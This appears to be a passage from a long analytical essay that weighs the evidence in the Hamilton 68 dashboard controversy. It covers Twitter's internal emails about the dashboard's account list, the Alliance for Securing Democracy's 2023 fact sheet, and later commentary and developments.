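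Taibbi's quotations are not always exact. In the Racket News article, he quotes Roth's October email as "not good evidence any of them are Russian". In InfluenceWatch's transcription, Roth wrote that good evidence was lacking on whether the chosen accounts "are or are not actually Russian". If the longer wording is right, Roth, who had just seen the list, was making the weaker claim that he could not tell. Taibbi also quoted another email as "hardly illuminating a massive influence operation" in the thread and "hardly evidence of a massive influence campaign" in the article, but that difference does not change the meaning.

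Nick Pickles, a policy official at Twitter, recognised one name on the list, Old Holborn. He followed the British satirist, described him as a "wind-up merchant" and could not remember him ever tweeting about Russia. Pickles also thought it odd that accounts with 5, 8 or 12 followers could be "propaganda gurus".

Berger's in-groupness formula may explain why the list included tiny accounts. An account with eight followers, six inside the network and two outside, has a multiplier of 6/2 = 3, six times that of Carol, the retired teacher in the earlier example. The charts also counted tweets regardless of audience size, so an account with eight followers could move them as much as one with 80,000. Pickles was right that such accounts could hardly have influenced anyone, but they could still have affected what journalists saw on the dashboard.

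### Why Twitter did not go public

Roth proposed giving ASD an ultimatum: "you release the list or we do". After news stories blamed Russian bots for tweets about the Parkland shooting, another employee asked why Twitter couldn't say that it had investigated and that citing the dashboard was "wrong, irresponsible, and biased".

Emily Horne, who ran global policy communications, advised caution about criticising ASD in public. Carlos Monje, the director of public policy, wrote that he was frustrated too but that "we have to play a longer game here". Neither gave a reason in the emails that Taibbi quoted. Taibbi attributed their caution to ASD's political connections, while Soave (2023), in *Twitter Files*, an article for the libertarian magazine Reason, attributed it to fear of bad press. Both pointed out that staff who had urged caution later worked for Democrats. Horne joined President Biden's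 White House and Monje advised his transportation secretary, but they took those jobs about three years after the early 2018 decision, so the jobs are weak evidence about it.

Twitter was also already facing criticism in Congress for finding too few Russian accounts. In the autumn of 2017 it told Senator Mark Warner that it had suspended 22 accounts it suspected of being Russian and that another 179 might have Russian ties. Warner called its review "frankly inadequate on every level" (The Washington Times, 2023). If Twitter had attacked a group that reported Russian influence every day, it would have looked self-serving, even if its criticism was accurate.

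Carrying out Roth's ultimatum by publishing the list would have exposed the people he was worried about. Twitter could more safely have told the account holders privately, or announced, without naming any accounts, that 36 of the 644 had registered in Russia. That announcement would have corrected many news stories. Taibbi reported that the people on the list never found out they were on it, and the figure stayed secret for five years.

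Instead, Twitter's staff warned people privately. In an earlier instalment of the Twitter Files, Taibbi quoted Horne urging scepticism about the dashboard's account of #ReleaseTheMemo, which she called "a comms play for ASD". She said steering reporters away from such stories was "like shouting into a void". On 23 January 2018, before Senator Blumenthal published his letter about Russian accounts, Monje told one of the senator's aides that Twitter did not believe the accounts were bots. Another employee suggested warning the aide that the letter "could come back to make him look silly".

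Twitter's staff were largely right about #ReleaseTheMemo, though they overlooked some Russian activity. Roth reviewed the accounts that first posted the hashtag and found no Russian connection, and an internal memo described the engagement as "overwhelmingly organic". But checking the earliest tweets would miss accounts that joined later, as some of those behind the 5,000 foreign mentions probably did.

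Schmidt (2023), in *Twitter Files Extra*, reported that in December 2018, after ASD had closed the dashboard, Twitter executives were also sceptical of a Senate-commissioned report on Russian activity, which someone who had helped design Hamilton 68 co-wrote. The executives again kept their doubts private.

### The people on the list

In the week before he published, Taibbi began contacting people whose accounts appeared in Roth's reconstruction. He told Hedges that he reached out to "probably a couple of dozen" and spoke to some of them by phone.

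Joe Lauria was writing from Iraq for Consortium News, an independent news site, while the dashboard was running, and later became the site's editor. He said organisations like Hamilton 68 were "in business to enforce an official narrative". Dave Shestokas, a Chicago lawyer who had written a book about the US Constitution, found his inclusion on the list "incredible". Sonia Monsour grew up during the civil war in Lebanon, where her father advised her to get rid of leftist books so that nobody could hold her politics against her. She had moved to the West to escape that kind of problem. A 73-year-old who spent winters in Florida asked how anyone could take them for a Russian bot.

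Jacob Levich, from Oregon, was one of the few who had heard of the dashboard. He compared the list to the blacklists of the McCarthy era and said there was "absolutely no sense" in which he was subject to Russian influence.

The interviews are good evidence that the list contained real people outside Russia, but they can't be used to estimate how many, because Taibbi didn't have a random sample. A reporter looking for people to interview will naturally start with accounts that have real names, and bots can't be interviewed. If he had picked 24 accounts at random and found a real Westerner behind every one, he could have been 95 percent confident that at least 88 percent of the accounts on the list belonged to real Westerners.

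The interviews also can't show whether these people spread Russian themes. Levich may well have been right about himself, but someone spreading them unwittingly would say the same thing. ASD replied that some of the people Taibbi described as ordinary had contributed to RT or worked for outlets that Russian state media often retweeted, but it would not say which people. Even if this is true of Lauria or Levich, it does not make either of them a Russian agent, and it would not explain why Old Holborn was on the list.

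A fair check would compare the 2017 tweets of people on the list with those of similar users who were not on it, as an outside audit could have done. Pickles's memory of Old Holborn's tweets is a very small version of this check. Taibbi had the names needed for a proper comparison, but his article doesn't include one.

### How many of the accounts could have been Russian

Country of registration is a useful clue, but Russian operators had good reason to hide it. The Russian behind the "Pamela Moore" account passed as an American in public but left evidence of a Russian origin in Twitter's records. A more careful operator might have used a non-Russian phone number and internet address, and Twitter would then have counted the account as non-Russian. The true number of Russian accounts could therefore have been higher than 36.

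The high share of English-language accounts is almost no help in determining who was Russian. ASD had built the list to follow messages aimed at Americans, and a Russian posing as an American would tweet in English. One would therefore expect a high share whether the list was full of trolls or Trump supporters.

Twitter was also not yet very good at identifying Russian accounts, so an account that looked clean to the company in October 2017 might not have looked clean a year later. On 13 October 2017, ten days after Roth's email, a task force wrote that it had found "no coordinated approach" by Russian actors and that most of the questionable accounts looked like "lone-wolf" activity. By 23 October it had reviewed 2,500 accounts by hand and connected 17 of them to Russia. Roth later testified that the team he led in 2017 had uncovered significant interference by Russian agents, and the company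 published an archive of it in October 2018.

Still, for most of the 644 accounts to be Russian, at least 323 would have to be, 287 more than Twitter counted. Nearly half of the 608 accounts registered elsewhere would then have to belong to Russians who had hidden their location. That is very hard to reconcile with Roth's judgement in February 2018, four months after he learned the names, or with the real people Taibbi reached.

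The claim that many of the accounts belonged to ordinary people is also well supported, if "ordinary" includes some journalists and political commentators. Removing the 36 accounts registered in Russia and the inactive or spammy accounts leaves roughly 390 to 480. Some of these could have been trolls that Twitter missed, but it would be surprising if fewer than half were genuine users.

Anyone with the reconstructed list could improve on this estimate in an afternoon by comparing the list with the Russian accounts that Twitter published from 2018 onwards. Finding 100 matches would mean that the dashboard had tracked many more trolls than Roth thought, while finding 5 would support him. Taibbi's article does not report such a comparison.

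### What is still missing from the record

Outsiders can't make the comparison themselves, because neither the full list nor Roth's full analysis seems to be public. In Racket News' *Responding to Hamilton 68*, Taibbi wrote that he had "excerpted" the analysis. He named some of the accounts and described the rest. There is a decent reason not to publish hundreds of names, and ASD had given a similar one. But readers of the Twitter Files, like the dashboard's readers in 2017, have to trust someone else's description of a list they can't see.

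The emails are also a selection. Taibbi acknowledged at the end of his thread that a third party had run the searches and that "material may have been left out". James Baker, a former Twitter lawyer, said under oath on 8 February 2023 that lawyers or other unidentified people had collected or reviewed at least some of the files before their release (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, *Protecting Speech from Government Interference and Social Media Bias, Part I*, 2023). Missing emails are unlikely to show that Roth thought otherwise, since he repeated his opinion over several months. They could easily change our understanding of why Horne and Monje held back, or of what Twitter told ASD.

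Roth could fill in some of the gaps, but he told the same hearing that Twitter had not given him access to his emails to prepare for it. His written statement criticised the Twitter Files for leaving out context about the company's dealings with government and did not mention Hamilton 68. Discussing Russian interference in Revolution.Social's podcast interview *Yoel Roth on Banning Trump, Battling Bots & the Difficult Job* (2025), he said he was struck by how many of the Russian accounts "weren't posting lies". He does not seem to have said anything further in public about the dashboard, either to stand by his emails or to qualify them.

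### Was it a scam?

The emails don't support Taibbi's most serious charge, which was about intent. "This was not faulty science," he wrote. "It was a scam." Roth called the methodology shoddy, which is a criticism of the science, and often used stronger language about the results. But he was judging the list from the outside and had no special knowledge of what its builders believed.

None of the emails that Taibbi quoted came from inside ASD. He inferred dishonesty from how implausible the list looked to him. In his reply to ASD's fact sheet, quoted by the conservative site Townhall, he wrote that he didn't "for a second buy" that the list's makers ever believed accounts like David Horowitz's were part of a network directed by Moscow. But Berger's paper had not said that Moscow directed every account, and the list's makers could sincerely, if wrongly, have counted Horowitz as an unknowing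 participant because a formula scored him highly.

Proving a scam would require evidence that the builders knew the list did not measure what they said it did. Strong evidence would include an email from the summer of 2017 in which the builders admitted that most of the accounts had nothing to do with Russian themes, or records of someone adding Trump supporters by hand after the scores had excluded them. ASD's working files could also clear the builders, for example by showing that they had checked a sample of accounts and believed it passed.

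Jonathon Morgan's conduct in Alabama is a reason for suspicion. During the state's 2017 special election for the US Senate, he took part in an operation that made it look as if Russian bots were supporting Roy Moore, the Republican candidate. Morgan called it a "small experiment", and his company denied having a political motive. The operation faked the same kind of activity that the dashboard was supposed to detect, and Morgan had helped build the fast metric used to choose accounts, so it would have been reasonable to want someone else to check his work. But he was one of four builders, the selection method was mostly Berger's, and nothing published about Alabama shows that anyone faked the Hamilton list.

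ASD has said that it talked with Roth's team while the dashboard was running, but the emails Taibbi quoted do not show exactly what Twitter told it. If Twitter told ASD in early 2018 that only 36 accounts had registered in Russia, then ASD kept the site up for most of a year without publishing the best available evidence about its own list. That would be hard to excuse even if everyone had acted in good faith in 2017. If Twitter only complained in general terms, ASD could more easily have believed that the problem was careless reporting.

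## How the Alliance for Securing Democracy answered, tested against its earlier documents

The Alliance for Securing Democracy replied on 27 January 2023, the day Taibbi published, with a fact sheet listing his claims and its answers. ASD argued that reporters, pundits and some lawmakers had misread the dashboard while it was running, and that Taibbi was now doing the same. Its earlier documents support it on the central point, that it had never described every account as Russian. They contradict it on what the accounts usually tweeted about, and leave real doubt about how carefully anyone had checked the list.

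### The fact sheet

ASD denied choosing accounts because they were "Russian bots". It wrote that Berger's formulas had picked out the most influential accounts in networks that spread Russian propaganda to American audiences, knowingly or not, so the list would naturally include "some genuine Americans". ASD also said it had disputed misleading news stories and had never shared the accounts in a way that could have helped anyone censor or defame their owners. It described its debates with Roth's team as "very frank and ultimately constructive".

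It did not dispute Roth's count of accounts registered in Russia, and by its own definition of "linked" it had no need to.

The Alliance for Securing Democracy's denial about bots is too broad. In his 2017 paper for the Alliance, Berger named accounts that "engage in automated behavior (bots)" as one of the three networks behind the list, so bot-like behavior was a reason for selecting some of the accounts.

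ASD also misapplied a quotation from that paper. It wrote that the team had selected networks for their engagement with content "generated by attributable Russian media and influence operations". Berger used those words to describe one kind of content on the dashboard, which he called "a relatively small proportion" of what the accounts tweeted, and not to explain how the team selected networks. One of the three networks did, however, start from campaigns synchronised with RT and Sputnik.

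The wording of the fact sheet seems to have changed early on, though the change made little difference to ASD's argument. The Washington Times (2023), which received a copy on the first day, quoted the sentence "The methodology never claimed this network represented 'Russian bots'", which is not on the present page. The newspaper's copy also described the accounts as "engaged" with Russian influence activities, while the present page has "linked". A quotation published a week later already had "linked", so ASD either revised the text within days or sent the newspaper an earlier draft.

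### Taibbi's rejoinder

In Racket News the next day, Taibbi called the fact sheet "embarrassing" and complained that ASD had explained itself only after his story came out. Days before publication, he had written to the press officers of ASD and the German Marshall Fund, told them he had the list, and asked how "hundreds of non-Russians" had ended up on it. When nobody answered, he tagged every member of ASD's advisory council on Twitter, which he later described as throwing a tantrum. In the Twitter Files thread, he said that Watts, MSNBC, The Washington Post, Politico, *Mother Jones* and Senator Feinstein's office had also refused to comment.

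Taibbi wrote in his email that the project was "one of the great media frauds of all time" unless ASD could explain the names, and he warned that his story would treat the advisory council as party to the fraud. Many press officers would advise against replying to such an email. But ASD had several days to offer the explanation it gave on 27 January, and readers of the original story would have been better off with it.

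Taibbi had a better argument in an archived copy of the dashboard's old web page. According to The Federalist's *2018 Senate Testimony Tells A Different Story*, the page divided the dashboard into two parts, official Russian media and "Content Tweeted by Bots and Trolls". The "Bots and Trolls" heading doesn't cover real people tweeting sincere opinions. A visitor who read only that heading would have misunderstood the dashboard in the way ASD later blamed on the press.

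### What ASD told the public in 2017

One sentence in Berger's paper is the best evidence for both sides. He wrote that the team had chosen the accounts for their "clear connection to Russian influence", but that Russia did not directly control all of them. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's launch post, five days earlier, had likewise described some of them as users who repeated Russian themes "on their own initiative", so its defence was not invented in 2023.

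The promise of a clear connection is harder to defend. Nick Pickles could not remember the British satirist Old Holborn ever tweeting about Russia. ASD refused to discuss individual accounts, so it never explained what Old Holborn's connection was supposed to be.

The builders' publicity was also much less careful than the paper. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's 2017 launch notice, *Fox Fellow Clint Watts and Colleagues Launch Hamilton 68*, advertised a display of "what Vladimir Putin wants American audiences talking about". In Politico's *Here’s what Russia’s propaganda network wants you to read*, Berger called it the "near-real-time output of Russian Influence Operations on Twitter". If Carol, the retired teacher in the earlier example, tweets her own opinion about a senator, her tweet is not the output of a Russian operation, even if Russian operators like it.

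Watts could have explained the difference on NPR that August, when the host asked how certain he could be that Russia was behind the bots attacking McMaster. In the excerpt in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Fox Fellow Clint Watts Was Interviewed by NPR on Russian Twitter Bots* (2017), he said the team started with state outlets, moved on to openly pro-Russian users, and identified the bots by the messages they amplified. This fairly summarizes much of the method but leaves out the people who might not have known they were in the network.

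Taibbi opened his thread with a video of Watts on television. Townhall reported that in the clip Watts said his team "tracked Russian accounts" and answered "right" to a statement about Russian bots spreading disinformation. "Russian accounts" plainly misdescribed the list, and Watts was the dashboard's best-known spokesman. His "right" may mean little, because people often say it just to show that they are listening. Racket News lists a similar exchange on MSNBC on 20 February 2018, when the host read out a headline about Russian bots and the Parkland shooting and Watts replied "Right". Eight days later, BuzzFeed News published his doubts about the bot story.

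### Did anyone review the whole list?

In 2017 Berger wrote that "we also manually reviewed the final list". In 2023 ASD wrote that the team "did not individually review or verify all accounts", because it was interested in the behavior of whole networks.

Both statements can be true. The reviewers could have scanned the list for obvious problems, such as the automated-tweeting application whose users they removed, without opening every account. ASD also called the list "dynamic" in 2023, so the team may have added accounts after the review. But few readers in 2017 would have guessed that the reviewers of the final list had skipped some accounts.

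The difference matters most for the claim of 98 percent accuracy, which Berger based on the metrics and "the subsequent manual review". That claim allows for 12 irrelevant accounts among 600. If the reviewers checked half the list and removed every mistake they found, all 12 could be among the 300 unchecked accounts, and the formulas alone would need to be 96 percent accurate on those. The 2015 formula did better than that on the top 200 ISIS accounts, but the 2013 formula was only 83 percent accurate on the white nationalist set, a rate that would leave 51 mistakes among the 300.

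ASD was still relying on the review in early 2018. The German Marshall Fund's *How to Interpret the Hamilton 68 Dashboard*, the page of clarifications for journalists, described the metrics and manual review together as "extremely accurate". ASD has not said how many accounts the reviewers opened.

### Ukraine, Russia and Syria "almost every day"

Roth had warned that conclusions drawn from the dashboard would "take conversations in conservative circles on Twitter and accuse them of being Russian". ASD replied that the data did not support this. It wrote that Ukraine, Russia and Syria were the main subjects of the accounts' top hashtags and phrases "almost every day" while the site was running.

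Its own review of the first year contradicts this. Schafer wrote in November 2018 that Ukraine and Syria were among the five most discussed topics over the year "despite rarely appearing as the most prominent topic on any individual day". On most days some American controversy came first. But a topic mentioned steadily can have a higher total for the year. If the accounts mentioned Syria 300 times a day, that would make 109,500 mentions in a year, while a scandal mentioned 3,000 times a day for two days would get only 6,000.

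ASD could have defended a weaker claim, that these subjects appeared somewhere on the charts almost every day. Including "Russia" in the list also makes the claim easier to support, because the word was so common in American politics. A Trump supporter who complained about "the Russia investigation" would have added to the count for Russia without any interest in Russian foreign policy.

ASD offered as evidence a screenshot from 14 February 2018, the day of the Parkland shooting, and pointed to another in a Daily Caller article of 9 April, when the Skripal poisoning was the leading theme. The screenshots come from two days out of about 500. The first is also a poor test of how the accounts reacted to Parkland, because the charts covered the previous 48 hours, most of which came before the shooting.

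Schafer's list of the busiest day in each month is a wider sample. From August 2017 to February 2018, the peaks coincided with a terrorist attack in Barcelona, the anthem protests, the Las Vegas shooting, a terrorist attack in New York, the move of the US embassy in Israel to Jerusalem and, twice, the Nunes memo. None was mainly about Ukraine, Syria or Russian foreign policy. Over the next five months, four of the five peaks coincided with the Skripal case, the air strikes on Syria, a Ukrainian journalist's faked death, and the summit between Trump and Putin. The busiest days aren't typical, so these 12 don't show what led the charts on ordinary days. But they fit Schafer's description much better than the fact sheet's.

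The websites that the accounts linked to are stronger evidence for ASD. In tweets containing "Trump", the ten most common domains included Fox News, Breitbart and the Gateway Pundit, and the only Russian state outlet was RT, in fourth place. The list for tweets about the NFL included no Russian outlet. RT came first in the lists for Ukraine and Syria, and the rest were mostly Russian state media, pro-Kremlin blogs and sites friendly to the Syrian government, along with YouTube. Neither of these two lists included a mainstream American news organisation.

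Schafer argued that the accounts won the trust of American conservatives by sharing articles from sites they liked, then slipped in Russian material on foreign affairs. Right-leaning domains were common, he wrote, because most accounts in the network "target conservative supporters of the president". Roth thought most of the accounts simply belonged to such supporters. The tables fit either view, because they could describe 500 Trump supporters who never mentioned Ukraine and 100 pro-Kremlin users who rarely mentioned football, or 600 accounts that mentioned both subjects. ASD had the data to settle this by counting how many of the accounts that linked to Breitbart also linked to RT.

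ASD had also conceded much of Roth's point in its 2018 clarifications, where it acknowledged a "preponderance of themes" that seemed aimed at Americans on the right or far right. ASD warned readers not to conclude from this that the Kremlin mainly targeted conservatives. The fact sheet reproduces this passage under the same heading as the claim about Ukraine, Russia and Syria, but ASD did not try to reconcile the passage with the claim.

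### The dispute over Tulsi Gabbard

Taibbi wrote that news stories based on the dashboard had helped smear people like Tulsi Gabbard, a Democratic congresswoman who ran for president in 2020, as foreign "assets". ASD answered that it had closed Hamilton 68 "almost two years before the 2020 US presidential primary".

That is wrong by most of a year. The dashboard closed in December 2018, about 14 months before the first contest, in Iowa on 3 February 2020. ASD may have been thinking of the November 2020 general election, which came almost two years after the dashboard closed.

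The correct dates still favor ASD. Gabbard announced her candidacy in January 2019, after the dashboard had closed, so it could not have tracked Russian support for her campaign. One of the stories Taibbi displayed, NBC's "Russia's propaganda machine discovers 2020 Democratic candidate Tulsi Gabbard", appeared on 2 February 2019. Townhall dated another, about trolls who booed Joe Biden and boosted Gabbard, to November 2018, but it probably meant 2019, since neither was a candidate in 2018. Reporters could have used old Hamilton data or quoted the dashboard's builders after it closed, but Taibbi would need to show that from the articles themselves, because a screenshot of a headline is not enough evidence.

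### Corrections, and the charge of a blacklist

ASD's claim that it "consistently pushed back" against misuse of its data is partly true. It disputed the stories about Laura Ingraham and published its clarifications in 2018. The Federalist contrasted this with Watts's testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee on 17 January 2018, the day before the memo dispute began. Watts did not correct Senator Brian Schatz when Schatz said that the Senate candidate Roy Moore had gained about 20,000 Twitter followers over a weekend, many apparently in Russia, and that the anthem protests were "clearly" the subject of a Russian operation.

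This evidence is weaker than it looks. The Federalist attributed both claims to reporting on the dashboard, but the dashboard counted tweets from a fixed list and had no data on who followed Moore. The IRA's tweets later showed that Schatz was largely right about the protests. Watts's television remarks are a better reason to doubt that ASD's side was consistent.

The testimony is more relevant to whether anyone outside the project saw the list. Watts told the senators that he had tried to provide the Hamilton 68 platform to the US government through several agencies, and he seemed frustrated that they had not taken it up. ASD later issued a carefully limited denial, saying that nobody had shared accounts, publicly or privately, in a manner that "could have been used to censor, deplatform, defame, or silence" anyone on the list. Offering an agency the platform differs from handing over 600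 names, and no published document shows that anyone handed them over. But if no agency ever received the list, ASD could have said so.

"Blacklist" is a poor description of what is known. A blacklist works by naming people so that others will refuse to employ or publish them, but ASD kept the names secret. The list harmed the standing of their opinions, which reporters could dismiss as Russian whenever enough people on the list shared them.

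### Outside verdicts

Some outside writers mostly accepted ASD's account. Jackson Sinnenberg of The National Desk, an American broadcast news service, treated Taibbi's criticisms as hyperbolic and wrote that they added to the misunderstanding of the dashboard. Business Insider, by contrast, wrote in a headline that the supposed bot tracker "actually tracked Americans". This was a notable change, because in 2018 it had reported that Russian bots were rallying behind Ingraham. "Americans" was also too simple a description, since the list included RT, Canadians and Britons.

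Critics repeated some of the press's earlier mistakes. Soave, who sided with Taibbi, told readers that the dashboard monitored accounts "alleged to be Russian bots", a description ASD had been rejecting since early 2018.

In May 2023, the journalist Jacob Siegel submitted his Tablet magazine essay, *A Guide to Understanding the Hoax of the Century*, to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. In it, Siegel (2023) called Hamilton 68 a "high-level hoax" and compared it with Senator Joseph McCarthy's secret list of supposed communists. Twitter had questioned the dashboard in its reply to Congress in January 2018, and its staff had privately warned reporters and a senator's aide, contrary to Siegel's claim that neither Roth nor anyone else at Twitter had "said a word".

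Siegel found an article from August 2016, a year before the launch, in which Watts and Weisburd described a "melding of Russian-friendly accounts and Trumpkins" on Twitter. Siegel took this to mean that anyone who supported Trump might be a Russian agent, which goes well beyond what they wrote. More likely, it shows that two of the four builders already expected Trump supporters and pro-Russian accounts to form a single network. Researchers who expected this might take a list full of Trump supporters as a sign that their method was working. That would be a serious bias, but it also makes it easier to believe that they were sincere.

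Siegel complained of a "great wall of silence" in the national press, but the Daily Dot, an online news site, covered the dispute on 30 January. It disclosed that three of its stories had relied on the dashboard, though it did not say in that article whether it would correct them. Newsweek and Raw Story had withdrawn their articles about Al Franken long before, for errors unrelated to who was on the list. Taibbi urged readers to distrust any outlet that did not disavow its Hamilton stories. Stories that called the monitored accounts Russian bots do need correcting, but a blanket retraction would go too far, since a story reporting only that a group of those accounts had used a hashtag could still be accurate.

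The argument has continued along the same lines. Matt Orfalea, who made the video for Taibbi's thread, still called the dashboard a hoax in *Orf vs. The Memory Hole* (2025). He emphasised its ties to three former CIA directors, but these don't help determine who was on the list. In *When Matt Taibbi Met Mike Benz*, Renée DiResta accused the Twitter Files writers of cherry-picking emails and cutting some in half. She once worked for Morgan's company, New Knowledge, and her main example is a false figure about the 2020 election. Her criticism is therefore a reason to want Roth's full emails, but it does not show that Taibbi misquoted them.

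### Hamilton 2.0 and the merger

ASD wrote in the fact sheet that its talks with Twitter contributed to its decision to retire Hamilton 68 and influenced the design of the replacement. This suggests that Twitter objected to more than careless reporting, since ASD gave up the secret list as well as changing its advice to journalists.

Hamilton 2.0, which opened in 2019, covered only sources that the Alliance for Securing Democracy (ASD) could attribute directly to the Russian, Chinese or Iranian governments, such as officials, embassies and state media. ASD published the list of accounts, so anyone could check it. It also added a small set of global media accounts for comparison, a modest version of the baseline that the original had lacked. But the new site could not detect covert operations, such as a troll posing as a Tennessee Republican, which the first dashboard was meant to catch.

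On 13 July 2023 Twitter cut off the site's API access, and new tweets stopped arriving. ASD kept the old data online and promised an updated dashboard covering more platforms.

ASD left the German Marshall Fund on 1 January 2026, when it merged into the US branch of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a group that studies extremism and disinformation. In ISD's announcement (2025), David Salvo, ASD's outgoing managing director, called the merger a "force multiplier" for its research. The announcement did not mention Hamilton 68.
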